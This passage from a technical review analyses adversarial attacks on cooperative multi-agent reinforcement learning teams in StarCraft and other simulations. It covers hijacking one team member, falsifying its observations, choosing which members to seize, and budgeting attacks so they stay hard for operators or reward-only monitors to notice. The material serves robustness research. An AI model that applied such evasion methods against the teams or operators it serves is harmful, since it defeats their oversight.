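The attacker can train under this budget without knowing the original policy, because it can treat the steps it doesn't control as part of the environment, as it does the teammates' fixed policies. But it would need the original policy's action probabilities, or an estimate of them, to train with a penalty for deviating from normal behaviour.

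*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a different kind of budget, a maximum number of attacks, $K$. The difference matters when an attack's effect depends on its timing. In a battle of 150 steps, an attacker with $K = 15$ and one with $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$ may both alter about 15 steps. The first can save all its attacks for when the armies meet, but the second has a one-in-ten chance of control at every step, so it will almost never control 15 in a row.

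### What the budget guarantees

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the budget limits three effects of the attack: the loss in the other agent's value (its expected discounted return, with rewards between 0 and 1), the change in the state distribution (how often the game visits each state), and the change in the next-state probabilities that the other agent faces at a single step. The limits depend on the discount factor $\gamma$, and the example uses the common value of 0.99 with a budget of 0.3.

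| What the budget limits | Limit | Limit in the example | Largest possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of value | $2\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)^2$ | 6,000 | 100 |
| Change in the distribution of states | $2\gamma\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ | 59.4 | 2 |
| Change in next-state probabilities at one step | $\epsilon_\pi$ | 0.3 | 1 |

In the example, the first two limits guarantee nothing, because they are far above the largest effect any attack could have. At this discount factor, the limit on lost value would be informative only if the budget were below 0.005, and the limit on the distribution of states only if it were below about 0.01. The limits are loose because one altered action can change the rest of the game, and the proofs must cover the worst case. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their limit on lost value may be far from tight when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

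The single-step limit holds at practical budgets. Suppose an attack is as likely as not, and an observer has to guess from one step whether it is under way. With a budget of 0.3, the observer can be right at most 65% of the time. Over a long game, though, the observer can combine evidence from many steps, so the single-step limit doesn't determine how long the attack will stay hidden.

### Results from competitive games

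The formula in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* also covers cooperative agents, but all the paper's experiments use competitive games. The paper tests attacks in RoboSumo, where two simulated robots with many legs wrestle, and a defence in Kuhn poker, a very small card game for two players.

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues compared an attacker with a budget of 0.2 to an attacker with full control that won equally often. The limited attacker changed the opponent's observations much less. Matching the win rates makes this a fair test of visibility, but it doesn't show how much the limit lowers the attacker's win rate, since an attacker with full control can normally win more often.

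In a separate set of results, the attacker's score against an undefended opponent fell as its budget shrank. The score, which is the share of games won plus half the share tied, was 0.90 with full control, 0.78 with a budget of 0.7 and 0.59 with a budget of 0.3. If a normal wrestler would score about 0.5, full control raises the score by 0.40. A budget of 0.7 achieves 70% of that increase, and a budget of 0.3 achieves less than a quarter.

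Smaller budgets also changed the distribution of states less in all three versions of RoboSumo the researchers tested. They published animations in which the limited attackers look more like ordinary wrestlers. These are reasonable signs that limited attackers are harder to notice, but the study did not test whether a person or a detection program could pick them out.

The figures for attack budgets in RoboSumo probably don't carry over to a cooperative team. In RoboSumo, the original policy had learned to win, so it continues to work against the opponent when the attacker loses control. In a team, the original policy goes back to helping and may repair some of the damage, which would make a small budget less useful to the attacker.

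But some teamwork fails after a single lapse. If a task needs the member to act correctly at five particular steps, a budget of 0.3 leaves a 17% chance ($0.7^5$) that the original policy controls all five. On 3m, a team that had won nearly every battle lost more than half its battles when one Marine acted at random a quarter of the time. That is the closest evidence from a cooperative team, and it suggests that an attacker could keep to a tight budget and still do serious harm.

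### Why open sabotage can still work

Most takeover experiments set no budget, and their attackers are often easy to spot in a replay. The Stalker that Lin and colleagues trained left its team immediately and hid until the others were nearly defeated. It then approached the enemy and usually backed away once the enemy could see it, which got it killed. The attacker trained by Guo and colleagues similarly stayed behind its teammates while they fought, and went forward to die only after they were all dead.

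The teammates still lost, because their training had not prepared them for a member that stopped cooperating. Coordination relies on every member carrying out its assigned action, as *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) points out. When the compromised agent is within range, its teammates still react to it in the way that worked when it was cooperating.

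In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, an undefended team of simulated robots had learned to gather tightly and wait for stragglers. Waiting had always worked in training because every robot tried to join the group. When the attacker stayed away, the others waited indefinitely. The attacker did not need to disguise its behaviour, since its teammates had no rule for giving up on a missing robot or going after it.

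Looking normal therefore matters to an attacker mainly when a human operator, or a team with a suitable rule, can respond to abnormal behaviour. *BARD-MARL* (2026), a method for teams of traffic signals, gives each member a suspicion score and can cut the communication links to those it flags. SMAC teams have no such links to cut, because each unit gets its allies' positions from the game. Even if a team could identify the deserter, it would still have to win the battle with one unit fewer.

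## Which attacker behaviours do the damage

A takeover can do damage through lost contribution, which is the help the member no longer gives, and through active harm, which comes from what the attacker does instead. A Marine that deserts causes lost contribution, while one that leads a teammate into an ambush and then runs away causes active harm as well. Developers can make up for lost contribution with a spare unit, but to counter active harm they need teammates that are harder to mislead.

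Replays show how attackers behave but not how much damage each behaviour does. The five studies that describe replays rely on a few battles or games that the researchers watched, and none counts how often each behaviour occurred.

### Withdrawal and a late death

In StarCraft, attackers most often leave the team, wait until the others are dead or nearly dead, and then walk into the enemy. Lin et al. and Guo et al. both trained attackers that did this, and Liu et al. saw it on the 3m map under three of their four attacks. Their timed attacker ran away only when the team was getting close to the enemy.

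Withdrawal deprives the team of the unit's health as well as its firepower. While the enemy shoots at one Marine, it isn't shooting at the others, so even a Marine that never fires gives its team some time. The attacker would provide that help if it charged in first, but it arrives last and leaves its teammates to absorb the enemy's fire.

The death probably matters little. A SMAC team also loses when time runs out. The greedy Stalkers that Lin and colleagues tested stayed hidden and survived, but their team still lost about 99% of its games.

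Three groups observed attackers withdrawing in separate experiments, which is good evidence that they do, but attackers may not have to learn this behaviour. Liu and colleagues' description of withdrawal also covers their random attack, and a unit that wanders away from a battle will usually outlive those that stay to fight.

Once the attacker is out of its teammates' sight, they can't distinguish it from a dead unit. It then has almost no way to mislead them, so nearly all the harm comes from the team losing its contribution.

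### Luring a teammate

The counterfactual attacker of Liu and colleagues, which was rewarded for changing what its teammates did, behaved differently on 3m, sometimes drawing a teammate into attacking the enemy and then running away. Lin and colleagues also saw their Stalker lure teammates at times, but they give no details. Luring presumably works because the units have learned to attack together, so when one advances, the others tend to join in.

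It isn't clear that luring harms the team more than running away does. At a 25% attack rate, the team won about as many battles with the counterfactual attacker as with the timed one, which just ran away. At full control, the team lost every battle under every attack. Minority influence drew a robot away from its group, which is better evidence that an attacker can lure a teammate.

In cooperative navigation, the counterfactual attacker left its landmark just before a teammate reached another, and the teammate then stood between the two empty landmarks for the rest of the game. Liu and colleagues conclude that the attacker succeeded by manipulating what its teammate observed. This is plausible, but an agent might hesitate in the same way if the attacker were simply missing, because the team would have more landmarks than agents. Under full control, the team also covered about as many landmarks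 against this attacker as against a random one, so either this behaviour was rare or random movement confuses teammates just as much.

### Splitting the team and scattering its fire

Li and colleagues give the most detailed account of a joint failure, from a battle on 10m vs 11m under adversarial minority influence. The attacker's nine teammates split into a group that moved straight east towards the enemy and a group that went north first and arrived later. The early group faced the enemy's full force while the rest had nobody in range. The Marines also fired at different enemies instead of concentrating on one at a time.

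Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, shows why a force kills fewer enemies when it arrives in parts. If every unit can shoot at every enemy and both sides shoot equally well, a force's strength is the square of its size. In a fight to the death, the winner loses as much strength as the loser started with. If nine Marines attack eleven enemies together, they leave $\sqrt{11^2 - 9^2} \approx 6.3$ alive, so they kill about 4.7. If four arrive first and the other five come after those four have died, they leave $\sqrt{11^2 - 4^2 - 5^2} \approx 8.9$ alive and kill about 2.1.

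Scattered fire hurts the team because a wounded enemy does as much damage as a healthy one. Suppose that nine Marines each fire once per step and that an enemy dies after nine hits. If they all choose the same target, one enemy dies at each step, and the eleven enemies fire $11 + 10 + \dots + 3 = 63$ shots over nine steps. If each Marine chooses a different target, no enemy dies until the ninth step, and the enemies fire 99 shots. The Marines kill nine enemies either way, but the enemies fire about 57% more shots when the Marines scatter their fire.

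The split and the scattered fire are clear cases of active harm if the attacker caused them. To show that it did, Li and colleagues would have to repeat the battle with one Marine missing or idle and compare arrival times and the number of enemies under fire, but they report neither figure.

They do show that the attacker's oracle, which chose a harmful target action for each teammate during training, favoured this behaviour. It chose "north" for teammates 3 and 7 at the start, and different enemies for teammates 3, 7 and 9 later. But it also chose stopping or moving back west for teammate 9 while that Marine was moving east. Even where a teammate took its target action, it might have done the same without the attack.

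### Collisions and hovering at the edge of sight

The attackers that Chen and colleagues added to already complete teams could get in their teammates' way. In the replay, two attackers trained with CuDA2 ran into their teammates at the start of the battle, then moved back and forth at the edge of the teammates' observation range. Attackers trained only on the negated team reward ran away. One of the two random attackers wandered to the edge of the map, where the enemy could not find it.

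Collisions push Marines out of formation, so they may arrive at the fight in separate groups. Hovering at the edge of a teammate's range may exploit the way SMAC handles distant allies, because each time the attacker crosses that edge, an ally seems to die or come back to life. A policy that has learned to retreat when allies die might react every time. Hovering would only work if the fixed policies receive information about the added units, which is uncertain.

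The replay can't show which of the two behaviours does more damage. Researchers could find out by letting units pass through each other, which would remove the collisions, or by hiding the attackers from their teammates' observations, which would make the hovering useless.

### Crowding a landmark and revealing a secret

Liu and colleagues also saw their counterfactual attacker move to a landmark that a teammate had already covered. This wastes the attacker's effort, but the team covers no fewer landmarks than if the attacker had wandered off. The move does active harm only if the attacker pushes the teammate away or if the team loses reward for collisions, as it does in the usual version of this task.

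In physical deception, the attacker can reveal the target to the opponent by leaving the decoy landmark. The two agents normally cover one landmark each to hide which is the target, so when the attacker leaves, only the target is still covered.

It's unclear how well this works. The caption to one replay says that the opponent used the clue and moved towards the target, but the text about the same figure says that the opponent doesn't always use the clue, and that it stands still. If the opponent trained against teams that kept up the deception, it may have had little chance to learn what an empty decoy means.

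Even when the opponent uses the information the attacker leaks, the attacker has only stopped acting as a decoy. A team without that member would also reveal the target, so the damage from the leak may come only from losing the member's contribution.

Liu and colleagues also criticise the remaining agent for staying at the target after its partner has left. But the team earns its reward when at least one member reaches the target, so staying may well be the right choice.

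### Measuring the two kinds of harm

To separate lost contribution from active harm, a researcher has to know how the team does without the member. Let $J_{normal}$ be the team's average reward without an attack, $J_{removed}$ its reward with the member missing, and $J_{attack}$ its reward under attack. Then

$$J_{normal} - J_{attack} = \underbrace{(J_{normal} - J_{removed})}_{\text{lost contribution}} + \underbrace{(J_{removed} - J_{attack})}_{\text{active harm}}.$$

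In Lin and colleagues' experiments on 2s3z, a Stalker that acted at random lowered the team's reward by 8.90 points, or 84% of the 10.61-point drop caused by their trained attacker. That 84% doesn't isolate the effect of losing the Stalker's contribution, because a random Stalker also helps the team by accident and hurts it by moving erratically.

The published figures aren't enough to determine how these effects balance. The trained attacker does 0.61 points of active harm if the team would score 10 without the Stalker, but 4.61 points if the team would score 14. In the second case, the random Stalker does 2.90 points of active harm.

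Several controls would help to separate the two kinds of harm:

| What happens to the member | What the comparison measures | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from the start | The loss of its contribution alone | Nobody directly; Guo and colleagues make an informal comparison |
| Stands idle | The same loss, plus any effect of its presence | Chen and colleagues, with added units |
| Acts at random | Erratic movement, together with some accidental help | Lin and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues |
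| Follows a trained attacker | Whatever sabotage the training has found | All five studies |

The greedy Stalkers of Lin and colleagues roughly stand in for a removed member, because they walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed there. If they also left their teammates' sight, the team was in almost the same position as one that started a Stalker short. It scored 10.52 and 10.58 with these Stalkers and 9.39 with the trained attacker. On this reading, about 9.5 of the 10.61 points lost with the trained attacker came from the Stalker not contributing, and little more than one came from active harm.

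Active harm could account for a larger share of the damage in a larger team, where each member contributes less. Under the square law, losing one unit leaves a team of three with 44% of its strength, a team of five with 64% and a team of eleven with 83%. On a map like 3m, losing one Marine does so much damage that active harm can add little.

The 11m map, with eleven Marines on each side, is a better place to look for it. Without an attacker, Guo and colleagues' teams killed all eleven enemies and lost an average of 2.00 Marines with QMIX and 2.81 with MAPPO. By the square law, their Marines were about three times as effective as the enemy's with QMIX and a little over twice as effective with MAPPO. Ten such Marines should still beat eleven enemies, with about seven or eight surviving. But when an attacker controlled one Marine, the QMIX team won 2 of 32 battles and the MAPPO team won none.

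Guo and colleagues make a similar comparison with real teams. Ten trained Marines beat eleven almost every time on 10m vs 11m, but ten Marines and an attacker nearly always lose on 11m. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, and a natural explanation is that the attacker actively harms its team.

The comparison has a weakness, though, because the ten Marines had probably trained as a team of ten. SMAC's observations have a separate entry for each ally, so a network trained for eleven Marines would need changes to work with ten. Policies trained for a team of eleven may also do badly with ten even if nobody misleads them. A fairer test would be to kill one Marine at the start of the 11m battle and leave the other ten policies unchanged. This would be easy because the networks already handle dead allies.

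Another test would hide the attacker from its teammates, as Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner. Researchers could replace what the teammates observe of the attacker with a recording of that member behaving normally. If the team then did better, the attacker must have been misleading it. If not, the loss came from missing help or physical contact. None of the five studies reports such a test.

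### Why added attackers come closest to isolating active harm

Chen and colleagues add their attackers to a complete team, so the team loses no member's contribution. Any fall in the win rate must therefore come from the attackers' presence or their actions.

Their idle attackers help separate these two causes. An extra Marine that stands still is an obstacle and an unfamiliar sight, but it does nothing else to disturb the team. CuDA2 lowered the win rate more than idle attackers did, so its attackers' behaviour must matter.

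Some of that difference may still come from withheld help, because an idle Marine near the fighting can draw enemy fire and one that moves away doesn't. The drop from the complete team's own win rate is therefore the safer measure of active harm.

The attackers trained on the negated reward ran away even in this setting, where the team loses at most a decoy when they leave. In a takeover, the team would lose a fighting unit. Training on the negated reward seems to lead easily to withdrawal, whether or not withdrawal does much damage. This may explain why an extra reward for disturbing teammates helped the attackers here.

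The original Marines never trained with the added attacker, so they have not learned to rely on it. An attacker that takes over a trusted member can exploit the others' reliance on that member, for example by leaving a gap where they expect cover. CuDA2 shows that a hostile ally can do active harm, but it does not show how much harm a seized member could do.

### Which member the attacker seizes

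Li et al. and Guo et al. give the attacker control of the first agent in the team. Lin et al. give it one of the two Stalkers, and Liu et al. give it one of the three Marines. None of them repeats the attack with a different team member to see whether the choice matters.

Which agent the attacker controls probably matters on 2s3z, where the units have different jobs. Lin et al. and Guo et al. both attacked through the first agent, which on that map is a Stalker, a unit with a long-range weapon. Seizing a Zealot would instead weaken the front line that protects the Stalkers. In a simulated robot body, the first agent controls a particular joint, and some joints drive the body forward more than others.

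On a map with only Marines, the units have the same abilities but start in different positions. A Marine in the middle of a formation can collide with more teammates than one at the end, and more teammates can see it.

The damage from seizing the first agent is therefore neither the worst case nor the average. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot choose which agent it controls, so a fair estimate would average over all of them. A developer who wants the worst case can train one attacker for each agent. For a team of ten, this means ten training runs, which take a lot of compute but are feasible.

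### Finding the most damaging members of a large team

The number of possibilities becomes a problem when an attacker can seize many members at once. There are ten ways to choose one agent out of ten, but more than $10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 out of 1,000. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2025, studies how to find the group $\mathcal{K}$ of $k$ members that would let the attacker do the most damage:

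$$\min_{|\mathcal{K}| = k} \; \min_{\pi^\alpha} \; J_{attack}(\mathcal{K}, \pi^\alpha).$$

The study proves that choosing which members to seize is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with team size. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which is to pick $k$ sets that together contain as many different items as possible. Each team member corresponds to a set, and each item to a job worth one point. Seizing a member disables every job in its set.

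The member that does the most damage when seized alone may not belong to the most damaging pair. Suppose a team has six jobs, and seizing a member disables every job it takes part in. Member A takes part in jobs 1, 2, 3 and 4, member B in 1, 2 and 5, and member C in 3, 4 and 6. An attacker that can seize only one member does the most damage by taking A, which disables four jobs. If it can seize two, taking A and either of the others disables five jobs, but taking B and C disables all six.

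In this construction, the seized members only stop contributing, so choosing which group to seize is hard even when the seized members do no active harm. The result does not apply to seizing a single member, because there are only as many options as members.

Training an attacker for every possible group would take far too long, so the study estimates the damage from recordings of normal play. For each member $i$, it learns a value $V^i$ using the update

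$$V^i \leftarrow r + \gamma V^i_{next} - (\epsilon_i + \xi + \epsilon_i \xi)\,\|Q^i\|.$$

The first two terms are the usual reward and discounted future value, and the last is a penalty for the attack. $\epsilon_i$ is 1 if the attacker fully controls member $i$ and 0 if it leaves that member alone, $\xi$ is the share of the team under attack, and $\|Q^i\|$ is the overall size of the member's action scores in normal play. The method picks members one at a time according to how much each lowers the average estimate. One version always picks the member that causes the largest immediate drop, and another uses reinforcement learning to plan ahead.

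The study also claims that splitting the problem this way preserves the best solution, which is hard to reconcile with the hardness result. Under full control, $\xi$ is the same for every group of $k$ members, so the final estimate depends on the group only through each member's own $\epsilon_i$. The best group is then the $k$ members with the largest individual drops, which is easy to find. The estimate seems to leave out the overlaps between particular members that made the original problem hard. The derivation also holds the scores $Q^i$ fixed, although an attack changes how the rest of the game unfolds.

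Still, the estimates are useful in practice. Researchers trained real attackers for a range of groups and compared the results with the predictions. The correlation was 0.97 in Battle, where two large armies fight on a grid, and 0.91 in Taxi, where taxis meet ride requests across a map. A third test used the Vicsek model, which simulates a flock's movement with simple rules.

The tests covered 18 combinations of team size and number of attackers, with up to 400 agents. One of the method's two versions did the most damage in 17 of them, beating random selection and four other methods. In a Battle team of 144 with 18 attackers, the team's reward was 731 when the attackers were chosen at random and 505 when the reinforcement learning version chose them. With 8 attackers in a team of 64, the figures were 298 and 282, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs.

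The version that plans ahead beat the simpler one in 10 of the 18 tests, about as often as expected by chance if the two were equally good. In the Taxi results, the reported reward under random selection rises from 34 with 4 attackers to 884 with 36 in a team of 100. More sabotage should not help the team, so it is safer to compare methods only where the number of attackers is the same.

According to the estimates, the most damaging members are on the side facing the enemy in Battle and near the centre in Taxi, where most ride requests occur. Choosing the members with the most neighbours worked poorly in Battle because members in the middle of the crowd do less of the fighting. These patterns make sense, but they partly follow from the formula, since the penalty grows with $\|Q^i\|$ and members with high expected reward will therefore tend to look vulnerable. The members with the most to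 contribute may also be the most damaging simply because the team loses their contribution. The main comparison doesn't test this by leaving the chosen members idle or removing them.

The study also maps how one attacker affects each of the other members. In Taxi, the members to its left are harmed most, which the paper attributes to the attacker blocking their way to the busy centre. However, the published value function depends on the share of members under attack, not on the attacker's position. Unless the code differs from the formula, the map would look the same wherever the attacker stood, so it can't show that this attacker was blocking anyone. A direct test would be to let the taxis drive through the attacker and measure whether their earnings recover.

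## Takeover compared with falsified observations

An attacker who can't control a team member's actions may still be able to falsify what it observes. Both attacks affect the teammates by making one member act wrongly, so under certain conditions we can work out without an experiment which attack can do more damage.

### Why takeover should be at least as strong

Falsifying an agent's input amounts to changing its policy, as Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* Let $\bar\pi(a \mid o)$ be the probability that a member normally takes action $a$ after observing $o$, and let $g$ be the attacker's rule for replacing true observations with false ones. The member then behaves exactly as if it followed the policy

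$$\pi^g(a \mid o) = \bar\pi(a \mid g(o)).$$

An attacker who has taken over the member could also follow $\pi^g$, or choose any other policy. Let $J(\pi)$ be the team's expected return when this member follows $\pi$ and its teammates follow their fixed policies. A larger set of options can't have a higher minimum, so

$$\min_{\pi^\alpha} J(\pi^\alpha) \le \min_g J(\pi^g).$$

Sun and colleagues study a single agent, but the argument also applies to a team because teammates with fixed policies are part of the environment.

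The size of the gap depends on which actions the false observations can produce. Attackers usually work within a budget $\epsilon$, which limits how far they may change each feature of the observation. Suppose the team earns a reward of 20 if a Marine fights, 14 if it stands still and 9 if it deserts. If no observation within the budget makes the Marine's policy choose desertion, falsifying its input can only reduce the team's reward to 14, while a takeover reduces it to 9. If some permitted observation leads to desertion, the two attacks are equally strong.

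### When the argument does not apply

The argument applies only when both attacks target the same member. For example, four robots may carry a load that any three can hold up. An attacker who controls one robot can't drop the load by letting go, but falsifying the grip sensors of two robots can make both let go and drop it. The argument also doesn't cover AdapAM, which can deceive a different member at every step.

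*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* examines how damage grows with the number of members attacked. The teams must keep a safety cost below a threshold while earning their reward, and the attack falsifies observations to raise that cost. The paper proves an upper limit on the increase that grows roughly with the square of the number of attacked members, but only linearly with the budget $\epsilon$. Mistakes by several members can combine, as when two vehicles each drift a little and collide. However, an upper limit doesn't show that actual damage grows this fast.

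For a fair comparison, both attackers must also have the same information. A Marine does not observe enemies beyond its sight range, so an attacker who controls it but has only its observations may not know when its absence would hurt the team most. An attacker who sees the global state and falsifies the Marine's observations would know this and could time the deception better.

They must also have the same goal. The attack on safe teams tries to leave the reward almost unchanged, so that an operator who monitors only the reward doesn't notice. It chooses the attacked members' actions $\mathbf{a}$ by solving

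$$\max_{\mathbf{a}} \min_{\mathbf{c}} Q(s, \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{c}),$$

where $Q$ is the forecast of future safety cost, $\mathbf{b}$ is the other members' normal actions and $\mathbf{c}$ is a limited correction to them. In other words, it plans for the teammates' best possible response. Teammates with fixed policies may respond much worse than that, so the attack may pass over a more damaging option. A takeover attacker trained to minimise reward is pursuing something else, and the inequality does not say which of the two would cause more safety violations.

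The inequality compares the best possible attackers, but the attackers in experiments are trained and may not be optimal. A poorly trained takeover attacker can do less damage than a well-designed attack that falsifies observations.

### Deceiving a Stalker and controlling it

Lin and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two attacks. They attacked the same Stalker in the same QMIX team on 2s3z, first by controlling its actions and then by changing only its observations. In the second attack, the trained adversarial policy selects a target action at every step, and a separate procedure changes the Stalker's observation until the Stalker's own network selects that action.

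The observation has 96 features, each between −1 and 1. Changing one feature often moves the scores of all the actions in the same direction. The Stalker's health, for example, affects the team's expected reward whatever the Stalker does, so changing it may not change which action scores highest. Lin and colleagues therefore change two features at a time. For features $x_i$ and $x_j$ and target action $t$, they compute

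$$G_t = \frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial x_j}, \qquad G_{other} = \sum_{k \ne t}\left(\frac{\partial Q_k}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial Q_k}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

A pair of features is useful if $G_t$ and $G_{other}$ have opposite signs, because one change can then raise the target action's score while lowering the total score of the other actions. The procedure picks the pair with the largest value of $-G_t G_{other}$, changes both features by a small step and repeats. If it can't make the Stalker choose the target action, it tries again with a larger step.

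The table gives the best results for several versions of the attack. The last column is the average L1 norm of the change, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all 96 features.

| Attack | Cut in team reward | Change to the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control, regularised policy | 10.65 | None |
| False observations, regularised policy | 10.62 | 8.33 |
| False observations, unregularised policy | 10.54 | 9.01 |
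| False observations, lowest-scoring action, fixed step | 9.78 | 6.34 |
| False observations, lowest-scoring action, all features changed together | 8.36 | 20.37 |

Deceiving the Stalker did practically as much damage as controlling it. The difference of 0.03 points is too small to mean anything, since two nearly identical attacks in the direct-control tests differed by 0.06 points. The deceived Stalker also behaved much like the controlled one. It occasionally took an action the attacker hadn't chosen, but the attacker soon regained control.

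It is hard to say whether a change of 8.33 is small. Spread evenly, it would move each feature by about 0.09. But the procedure changes selected pairs of features, so five features could instead move most of the way across their range. Some SMAC features, such as unit type, can take only certain values, and a value in between would look suspicious. Lin and colleagues also tried changing only the continuous features and noticed no major difference in performance.

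### What the regularised policy contributes

Some target actions are hard to induce. Lin and colleagues noticed that the attack sometimes failed when the Stalker's network scored the target far below its preferred action. They therefore added a penalty to the attacker's training loss:

$$\left(y - Q^\alpha(o, a)\right)^2 + \beta d^2.$$

The first term is the usual DQN error. In the second, $d$ is the gap in score between the Stalker's preferred action and the target action, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The regularised attacker can choose a slightly less damaging action if it is easier to induce, and target difficult ones only when the extra damage outweighs the penalty.

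When the attacker controls the Stalker directly, the penalty should only weaken the attack, because the attacker doesn't need false observations to induce the Stalker's actions. But the team scored almost the same against the regularised attacker (9.35) as against the unregularised one (9.39). There seem to be many almost equally effective ways to sabotage this team, and some of them are easy to induce. This would explain how false observations could match a takeover here.

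The penalty itself contributed little. It lowered the reward by a further 0.08 points, which could be chance in tests of 100 games each, and reduced the change to the observation by 0.68. The adjustable step mattered more. With a small fixed step of 0.1, the team won 83% of its games against the unregularised attacker and 81% against the regularised one, but with the adjustable step it won none against either.

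At the same small step, the team won only 2% of its games when the target was the Stalker's lowest-scoring action. This result counts against the reasoning behind the penalty, because the lowest-scoring action always has the largest gap from the preferred one. The gap in scores evidently doesn't predict well how hard an action is to induce.

Sun and colleagues' attack does not need such a guide. It also has two parts, a "director" that learns how the agent's policy should change and an "actor" that searches for a false input to produce that change. The director trains with the actor in place, so it learns from what the actor achieves. The director also has fewer options to search. In an Atari game with 18 actions, for example, choosing how to change the action probabilities is much simpler than choosing every pixel of a false image.

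*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats Lin and colleagues' test on 2s3z over 10 random seeds with a newer observation-only attack. The new attack cut the team's reward more than both Sun and colleagues' method and the version of Lin and colleagues' attack that changes all features together. The experiment doesn't include a takeover, so it adds no evidence about how the two kinds of attack compare.

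### Why an attack without a target does worse

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a simpler way to falsify an observation. It moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction most reduces the network's preference for its best action. The basic version doesn't specify which action the member should take instead.

Against this untargeted attack, the team in Lin and colleagues' experiment still won 28.7% of its games, compared with 3.4% when the Stalker acted at random. A member that no longer takes its best action will often take its second best, such as firing at a different enemy, which may be almost as good. Random actions are frequently much worse. The features that move all the scores together also weaken the attack, because lowering the best action's score can lower the others too and leave it the highest.

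### The MARLSafe tests

Guo and colleagues' takeover results come from MARLSafe, a set of three robustness tests. One test falsifies observations, another takes over a team member, and the third corrupts the reward during training. They ran the tests on QMIX and MAPPO teams, with 32 games for each combination of team, map and attack. Each cell below gives the win rate, then the average team reward.

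| Team | No attack | False observations | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, 2s3z | 96.88% / 19.74 | 9.38% / 11.85 | 0% / 10.07 |
| MAPPO, 2s3z | 100% / 20.00 | 65.62% / 17.91 | 0% / 11.59 |
| QMIX, 11m | 100% / 20.00 | 0% / 9.76 | 6.25% / 9.88 |
| MAPPO, 11m | 100% / 20.00 | 31.25% / 14.62 | 0% / 10.53 |

Takeover did more damage in three of the four cases, but only the MAPPO results are clear. On 11m, the MAPPO team won ten games under false observations and none under takeover. If the two attacks were equally strong, all ten wins would come under false observations less than once in 2,000 tries. The QMIX team on 2s3z won three games under false observations and none under takeover, which would happen about one time in eight if the attacks were equally strong. According to the paper's text, win rates under false observations were below 15%, but this is true only of the QMIX teams.

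The exception is QMIX on 11m, where the team won two games under takeover and none under false observations. Equally strong attacks would produce that difference about one time in four. The rewards are almost identical, and takeover did more damage when measured by enemies killed, with the team averaging 4.81 kills under takeover and 5.53 under false observations.

The paper also doesn't say how many members had their observations falsified, whereas the takeover seizes one member. Its formula has all the members acting on the falsified state, and it describes the agents in general as chaotic and uncooperative. This suggests that the attack covered the whole team, but one sentence refers to "the attacked agent". If the attack did cover the whole team, the result on 11m can't contradict the argument for takeover, which compares the two attacks on the same member.

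The test also compares a trained takeover attacker with untargeted FGSM, the kind of attack that did badly in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The FGSM budget of 0.05 per feature is also small, since the changes to a 96-feature observation would add up to at most 4.8, compared with 8.33 in Lin and colleagues' best attack. A stronger observation-only attack might have closed much of the gap for MAPPO.

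Guo and colleagues suspect that MAPPO resisted the false observations better because of how it trains, since both teams use the same kind of network once deployed. MAPPO had no comparable protection against takeover.

### Whether resistance to one attack carries over to the other

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied that question directly and on a much larger scale in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained teams for 18 tasks in robot-hand manipulation, drone swarms, traffic control and voltage control, then exposed them to 13 kinds of disturbance, for a total of 82,620 experiments. They disturbed observations with random noise, a gradient attack that plans only one step ahead, and a learned attack. They disturbed actions with random actions, greedy worst-case actions, and a learned worst-case policy. They applied each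 of these to either one member or the whole team.

The learned worst-case policy for one member is the closest to a takeover, but the paper gives two different strengths for it. In the main text, the harmful policy is mixed in with a weight of 0.2, which would be partial control. In the appendix, the member follows the harmful policy with probability 1, which is a full takeover.

Teams that resisted disturbances to observations did not reliably resist disturbances to actions. MADDPG teams coped better with disturbed actions, while teams trained with MAPPO or the related algorithm HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. Li, Mao and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the random noise it adds to actions throughout training.

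They also conclude, on weaker evidence, that resistance to an attack on one member does not carry over to an attack on all members. Their statistical test for the difference between types of disturbance seems to use 156 correlations, but 13 kinds of disturbance form only 78 pairs, so it probably counts each pair twice. If each pair were counted once, the difference between types would still be significant at the 5% level, but the difference between attacking one member and attacking all probably would not be.

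These results are compatible with the argument that takeover is at least as strong as falsified observations. The argument is that a team able to withstand every possible takeover of a member can also withstand every falsified input to that member, and no team in the study was that robust. The two kinds of disturbance also test different things. When an attacker falsifies an observation, the member's own network may still choose a good action. In a full takeover, the attacker chooses the member's actions, so the result depends on the teammates alone. A team whose networks handle falsified observations well can therefore still fail when an attacker controls one member.

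The study doesn't show whether takeover or falsified observations do more damage, because it reports how results correlate across disturbances and its attack budgets have no common scale. A budget of 0.2 limits how far the input may change when observations are attacked, but it is a probability when actions are attacked.

### Attacks that need little access

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* asks how well falsified observations work when the attacker knows almost nothing about the team. One of its two attacks, Misalign, needs only recordings of what the members observe, without their actions. Members in the same situation usually have related observations, so a network $f$ can learn to predict member $i$'s observation $o_i$ from everyone else's, $o_{-i}$. The attack then changes each observation by an amount $\delta_i$, within the budget,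 so as to maximise the average prediction error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| f(o_{-i} + \delta_{-i}) - (o_i + \delta_i) \right\|^2.$$

After the change, the members' observations are no longer consistent with one another. For example, each Marine might see a different enemy as the weakest, so the team splits its fire among several targets.

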